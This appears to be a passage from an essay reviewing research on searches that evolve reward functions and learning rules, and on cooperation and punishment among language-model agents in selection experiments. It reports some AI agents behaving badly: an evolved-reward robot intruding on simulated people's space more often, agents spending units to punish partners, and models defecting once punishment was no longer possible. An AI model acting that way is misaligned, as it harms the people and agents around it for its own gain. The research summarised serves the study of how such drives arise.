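A search can't find a drive that its building blocks can't express. Leaving social terms out of the search space therefore rules out social drives, but an agent can still learn social behaviour. In the foraging example, suppose the reward function has a term for food in view but none for agents in view. Crowds strip the patches they visit, so an agent with a positive weight on visible food would also keep away from other foragers, but would join them wherever food was plentiful.

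In work first posted in December 2025, Cheng and colleagues gave their search four signals to combine into reward formulas. In the household and science tasks, these are the agent's success and the quality of its early, middle and late steps. The agent labels each action, for example as exploration or planning, and a simple check scores the step by whether the action fits its label. The language model that writes the formulas can output only the names of the signals, arithmetic symbols, digits and parentheses. So it cannot write a reward for another agent's success or failure, and the tasks involve only one agent.

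In the inner loop, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters attempts each task eight times and learns to favour the attempts that its formula scores above the average of the eight. In the outer loop, the proposer writes eight formulas, and each one trains a separate copy of the model. If $v_i$ is the share of validation tasks that copy $i$ completes, the reward for its formula is

$$A_i = \frac{v_i - \bar v}{\sigma_v},$$

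where $\bar v$ and $\sigma_v$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight scores. The proposer then becomes more likely to write formulas with a positive $A_i$. This is a relative score, but the eight copies never meet, so none can gain by lowering another's result.

After the search, Cheng and colleagues trained a fresh model with the best formula. The table shows how often it completed tasks in ALFWorld, the household simulator, and in ScienceWorld, where an agent does elementary-school science experiments in text. The last row shows the percentage of mathematics problems in the MATH dataset that a model with 3 billion parameters answered correctly.

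| Test | Reward for success only | Equal average of the four signals | Formula found by the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, familiar kinds of task | 71.1 | 85.4 | 89.1 |
| ALFWorld, new kinds of task | 29.7 | 30.5 | 65.0 |
| ScienceWorld, familiar kinds of task | 13.7 | 31.3 | 43.0 |
| ScienceWorld, new kinds of task | 10.9 | 18.0 | 30.1 |
| MATH | 59.1 | 54.9 | 60.5 |

The search helped most on tasks where the agent learned little from success alone. On MATH, where a correct answer is a reliable signal, it raised the score by only 1.4 points. This fits Sorg and colleagues' argument that additional rewards compensate for a learner's limits. However, the tasks and the size of the model both changed, so the table can't separate their effects.

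Cheng and colleagues also tried a version that chooses a new formula several times as the agent improves. In ScienceWorld, this raised success on familiar kinds of task from 43.0% to 95.3%, but on new kinds only from 30.1% to 31.3%. The best reward function depends on the learner, and the learner changes during training. A drive found with a small or untrained agent may therefore stop being useful as that agent trains, even before anyone tries it in a larger one.

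Cheng and colleagues suggest that engineers could cut computing costs by searching for the reward with a small agent, then using it to train a large one. They haven't tested this. If it works for social rewards too, small simulations would be much better evidence about large systems.

### Few candidates and noisy scores

A search can miss a drive that its search space can express if it tries too few candidates. The ALFWorld search trained 128 agents, eight at each of 16 outer steps, whereas each of Floreano and colleagues' populations went through half a million genomes. If a proposer writes a certain kind of formula 0.1% of the time, it has about a 12% chance of writing at least one in 128 tries.

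The scores are also noisy. At one outer step in ALFWorld, the proposer wrote the same formula three times, and the agents trained on it scored 0.875, 0.879 and 0.893. The standard deviation $\sigma$ of these scores is about 0.01. Suppose adding a drive to a formula raises the true success rate by $\delta$. In a single comparison with the original formula, the new one comes out ahead with probability

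$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $\delta$ is 0.02, the probability is about 92%. If $\delta$ is 0.002, it is only 56%.

Over hundreds of generations, selection can make a drive common if it wins 56% of its comparisons, but 16 steps are probably too few. Large outer loops should therefore mainly find drives that have a big effect on the score and those the proposer tends to write anyway. A simulation in which a drive took hundreds of generations to become common is a poor guide to what these loops will find.

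Noise also makes the resulting formulas hard to interpret. One formula that the search found was

$$r = g_1 + \frac{g_2\,g_3}{2} - \frac{g_4}{3},$$

where $g_1$ is success and $g_2$, $g_3$ and $g_4$ are the early, middle and late action scores. The minus sign looks like an aversion to well-labelled actions near the end. But this formula scored 0.859 at one outer step and 0.898 at another, so the sign may not mean anything.

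A search can find the right sign for a signal's weight when the effect is large enough. In an experiment with grade-school mathematics problems, Cheng and colleagues replaced the signal for correct formatting with its negative, and the proposer learned to give the negated signal a negative weight. If engineers added a signal for a rival's success, such a search could probably learn which sign raised the score.

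### Language models that write reward code

A language model that writes code can go beyond a short list of signals, but its program can use only the inputs it receives. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, had the language model Kimi K2 write 50 reward functions in five rounds. Each function takes a mathematics question and an answer from a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model, and returns a number. The smaller model trains for 500 steps on that number plus three fixed rewards for format and correctness. Before the next round, Kimi K2 receives the rankings of the earlier functions.

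The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.596 in the first round to 0.632 in the fifth. The best combination of reward functions reached 0.795, compared with 0.609 for the fixed rewards alone. These gains may be somewhat overstated, because Ahmadi and colleagues ranked the candidates on the same test questions they used for the final results. Five reward functions drawn at random from the 50 scored only 0.047 when combined. The model's proposals were therefore not reliably good, and the results depended heavily on which ones the search kept. None of the functions could reward harm to a rival, because their only inputs came from one model's work on one question.

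*EvoNav* comes closer to a social setting. Its robot crosses a space full of simulated people, and its reward code can use their positions. When the people's behaviour varied between trials, the robot trained on the evolved reward reached its goal in 93.2% of trials and collided with someone in 4.5%, compared with 89.4% and 7.9% for a robot trained on a leading hand-written reward. But the robot with the evolved reward spent more of its time intruding on people's space, 7.7% compared with 4.2%. The gap was wider when the people's behaviour didn't vary, at 8.9% compared with 3.1%.

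This result is unsurprising given how the search was set up. *EvoNav* started from a simplified reward with a bonus for reaching the goal, a penalty for collisions and a term for the distance remaining. The rules that screened the first candidates ranked success first, then progress, then collisions. A robot that cuts closer to people can take a shorter path, and these rules didn't penalise it unless it hit someone. The simulated people didn't compete with the robot, so spite offered it no advantage. The robot did less to avoid getting in people's way, and the most natural explanation is that the objective gave this little weight. Engineers building similar systems should probably worry about this kind of indifference before hostility.

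### Learning rules that work in larger agents

The best-known large outer loop searched for a learning rule rather than a reward function. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes the search and the rule it found, DiscoRL. The games supply the rewards as usual, and DiscoRL determines how an agent changes its behaviour after receiving them.

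Each agent in their system makes predictions that have no fixed meaning at first. A second neural network, the meta-network, takes in these predictions and the agent's rewards, and sets the targets for the agent's next update. The meta-network starts out random, so the first updates it produces are random too. Hundreds of agents learn under the same meta-network, each in its own environment. The outer loop then uses the gradient of the agents' performance to improve the meta-network.

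Oh and colleagues trained the first version of their rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games, then tested it unchanged on two collections of games not used in its training, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They added those collections to the training set to produce a second version, Disco103, and tested both versions on the games Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. The rules performed well on these unseen games, and training on more varied environments made them stronger. They also worked in agents with many more parameters and much more data than those used in the search.

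This is good evidence that a product of an outer loop can keep working in larger learners, but that product was a general method of learning. The agents' predictions came to track features of the near future, such as large rewards and how varied the agent's own choices would be. A rule that uses these predictions could push an agent towards some kinds of event more strongly than the game's rewards do, and so act rather like a drive. The rule would have had little opportunity to develop a social drive, because the agents that shared the meta-network never interacted, though some Atari games have a built-in opponent.

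Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, compared ways of running the outer loop. One method evolved a small neural network that served as part of the learning algorithm. Another asked a language model to write that part as code, starting from a standard algorithm. A third trained a new network to imitate the evolved one. The team tested each resulting algorithm both in the environments used for the search and in new ones.

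In the search for a function that limits the size of each update, the language model's code did worst in the environments used for the search and best in new ones. Its proposals stayed close to the standard algorithm, which people had already found to work in many settings. When the part to be designed had 20 inputs, the language model failed badly, even though the prompt explained what each input meant. Only the evolved network and its imitations could use these inputs. Training a network of the same size to imitate the evolved one sometimes improved performance in new environments, probably because the copy smoothed out details specific to the training environments.

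These results concern learning rules, and Goldie and colleagues ran only one search for each setting, with a language model from early 2025. If the results also apply to reward functions, the choice of search method matters for predicting drives. An evolved network would pick up whatever helped in its training environment, including an odd social weight, but that weight would be less likely to help elsewhere. A language model would mostly produce variations on rewards that people have already written. Simulations of evolving populations are more like the evolved network, so they may be of little use for predicting the results of a search in which a language model proposes the candidates.

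The choice of language model also affects the results. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* ran the same search with two models, in separate runs, to generate new learning rules. The best rules reached a fitness between 0.65 and 0.69 with GPT-5.2, and between 0.37 and 0.47 with Claude 4.5 Opus. Each model had only two runs, but the ranges are far apart. Training the proposer can matter more than its size. On the grade-school problems, agents trained on formulas from a frozen GPT-4o stayed at about 77% over seven outer steps, while those trained on formulas from Cheng and colleagues' much smaller proposer improved from 75.1% to 78.3%.

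### Event rewards and curiosity

Two older searches came closer to evolving drives. In 2019, Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind trained a population of 30 agents to play Capture the Flag, a video game in which two teams try to steal each other's flag. Each agent had its own rewards for events such as picking up the flag or tagging an opponent, including some that involved what teammates or opponents did. Agents with lower win rates copied the settings of more successful ones, with small random changes. The agents therefore learned from event rewards in the inner loop, while the outer loop selected for winning.

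Here, rewards did evolve in a population of fairly large learners that could help and hurt each other. But one team's win is the other's loss, so a penalty for an opponent's capture follows directly from the objective. As in the world with one item of food, behaviour in the game can't show whether such an agent is spiteful.

In *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms* (2020), Alet and colleagues used a single small grid world to search for short programs that reward an agent for exploring. Almost all the programs that did significantly well there also did well in two very different tasks, landing a simulated spacecraft and swinging up a jointed pendulum. Alet and colleagues then tried the 16 best programs on simulated walking robots. On one robot, these programs scored between 67.5 and 80.0, while simple baselines, such as a constant or random bonus, scored between −95.3 and −39.9. The programs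 did about as well on that robot as curiosity rewards designed by researchers.

*Meta-learning curiosity algorithms* is therefore direct evidence that a drive found in a tiny world can work in larger ones. Exploration may transfer especially easily, because an untrained agent is ignorant in every new world and usually benefits from looking around. A reward for rivals' losses may not transfer as well. The tagging calculation showed that it could become useless in a larger competition, even if the learners were identical.

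### Starting from human text

The robots and most of the other simulated agents began with random networks or random rules. Engineers who train language-model agents start with a model that has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and usually from further training. This starting point affects which behaviors selection can act on.

Suppose an agent with a random network chooses among eight actions, one of which is to tag a rival. It tags on about one step in eight and soon learns what tagging leads to. A language-model agent that is reluctant to harm others might tag only once in 10,000 steps. In a lifetime of 1,000 steps, it would have only about a 10% chance of tagging at all. A reward for rivals' losses would hardly ever affect what it learned, so selection would have little chance to favour that reward. Pretraining could also make tagging more likely, since human writing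 includes plenty of revenge and group loyalty.

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, ran the same selection procedure on three language models. Twelve agents, all using the same model, start with 10 units each. In each of 12 rounds, they form random pairs, and one member of each pair can give some of its units to the other, which receives twice that amount. The giver sees how generous its partner was in the previous round. The six richest agents survive, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and then write their own. The prompt tells every agent to maximise its own units.

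Over ten generations, agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually became more generous, those using GPT-4o became less generous, and those using Gemini 1.5 Flash showed little lasting change. Each model had five runs, and Claude's agents failed to build cooperation in two of theirs. The first generation gave away an average of 44% and 47% of its units in those two runs, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the three successful ones. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation needs a minimum level of initial generosity, though five runs are too few to establish a threshold.

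In another version, a giver could punish its partner by spending some units to destroy twice as many of the partner's. Gemini's agents did this in 14.29% of encounters, and their average wealth fell sharply. Claude's did it in 0.06%, and their average wealth rose. The payoffs, population structure and rule for survival were the same for both models, so a forecast based only on those would have missed this more than 200-fold difference in punishment.

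This doesn't mean that selection produced the difference. Let $\bar z$ be the average generosity of one generation and $\bar z_s$ that of its survivors. If the newcomers are more generous than the survivors by $m$ on average, then generosity changes by

$$\Delta \bar z = (\bar z_s - \bar z) + \frac{m}{2},$$

because newcomers make up half of the next generation. In an invented example, agents give 50% on average, the survivors give 48%, and the newcomers write strategies that give 56%. The next generation gives 52%. Generosity has gone up even though selection favoured the less generous agents. Vallinder and Hughes noticed that Claude's newcomers were often more generous than the survivors and GPT-4o's less so, but they didn't measure how much of the change this explained.

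*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) added the missing comparison. Twenty agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, answer the same arithmetic question in each of 25 rounds. They differ only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that each one reads first. In one market, an agent loses money for a wrong answer; in the other, it pays for each token, or piece of a word, that it writes. New agents replace those that go bankrupt, using rewritten versions of successful agents' prompts. In a neutral condition, the program randomly chooses which two agents to remove each round and whose prompts to rewrite, so changes can come only from the rewriting or from chance.

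| Condition | Correct answers, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy rose by 29 points in the neutral condition, which had no selection, and by 57 points in the market that punished mistakes. With ten runs per condition, the neutral rise wasn't statistically significant, so Pilgrim and colleagues can neither confirm nor rule out a bias in the rewriting. Without the neutral runs, a reader might have attributed the full 57-point rise to selection.

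Accuracy collapsed in the market that charged for tokens, although nothing there depended on accuracy. The model does arithmetic by writing out its working, so prompts that produced shorter answers also produced worse ones. Selection on one trait changed another because the two were linked in the model. In an agent-based model, the modeller decides which traits are linked. Hammond and Axelrod's agents, for example, inherit separate instructions for helping their own group and helping outsiders. If a language model's willingness to help its own group is tied to its willingness to help outsiders, selection against helping outsiders might also reduce helping within the group, making favouritism harder to evolve than in their simulation.

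Later experiments confirm that the choice of model matters, but they don't confirm that Vallinder and Hughes's ranking holds for newer models. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, asked four newer models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A simulated population of 12 agents then copied whichever strategies earned more until one attitude took over. When all three attitudes were equally common at the start and agents made no errors, cooperation won most often for 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models, whereas its predecessor GPT-4o had come last in Vallinder and Hughes's game.

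Some of this cooperation may reflect a lack of skill at aggression. Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies initially earned about 61% as much as its cooperative ones. When Zúñiga Bolívar had the model criticise and rewrite its strategies, the figure rose to 91%, and aggression took over in 23% of runs instead of 2%. A more capable learner could therefore become less cooperative under the same selection, even if it was no more inclined to be aggressive.

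Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, found even larger differences without any selection. Across 25 models, cooperation ranged from 1.5% of choices for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. It fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over four generations of OpenAI's models, while Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8%, so a forecaster can't assume that a company's next model will start from the same disposition as its last. GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative result need not contradict OpenAI's decline, because Zúñiga Bolívar told the models which attitude each strategy should have and so measured something different.

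Affonso also found a difference relevant to drives in the last round of games with a known end, when nobody can punish an agent for defecting. Anthropic's most advanced models still cooperated in 57% of these rounds, while Google's newest models cooperated until the last round and then always defected. The Google models' cooperation seems to have depended on the threat of punishment, while the Anthropic models' looks more like cooperation for its own sake, although it could also be a habit picked up from text in which people are rarely so calculating.

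Population structure still matters with pretrained agents. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) modelled users who switch to whichever agents earn more for their peers. It used strategies from three recent models in three games about shared resources. Large groups ended up mostly selfish in all three games. In groups of four, selection between groups partly restored cooperation in the games about paying into a common fund and harvesting from a common stock, but not in the game where players must contribute enough to avert a shared disaster. The direction of the effect in the first two games is consistent with the results from Floreano's robots and Wang and colleagues' reward networks, although here selection acted on written strategies and left the models' own drives unchanged.
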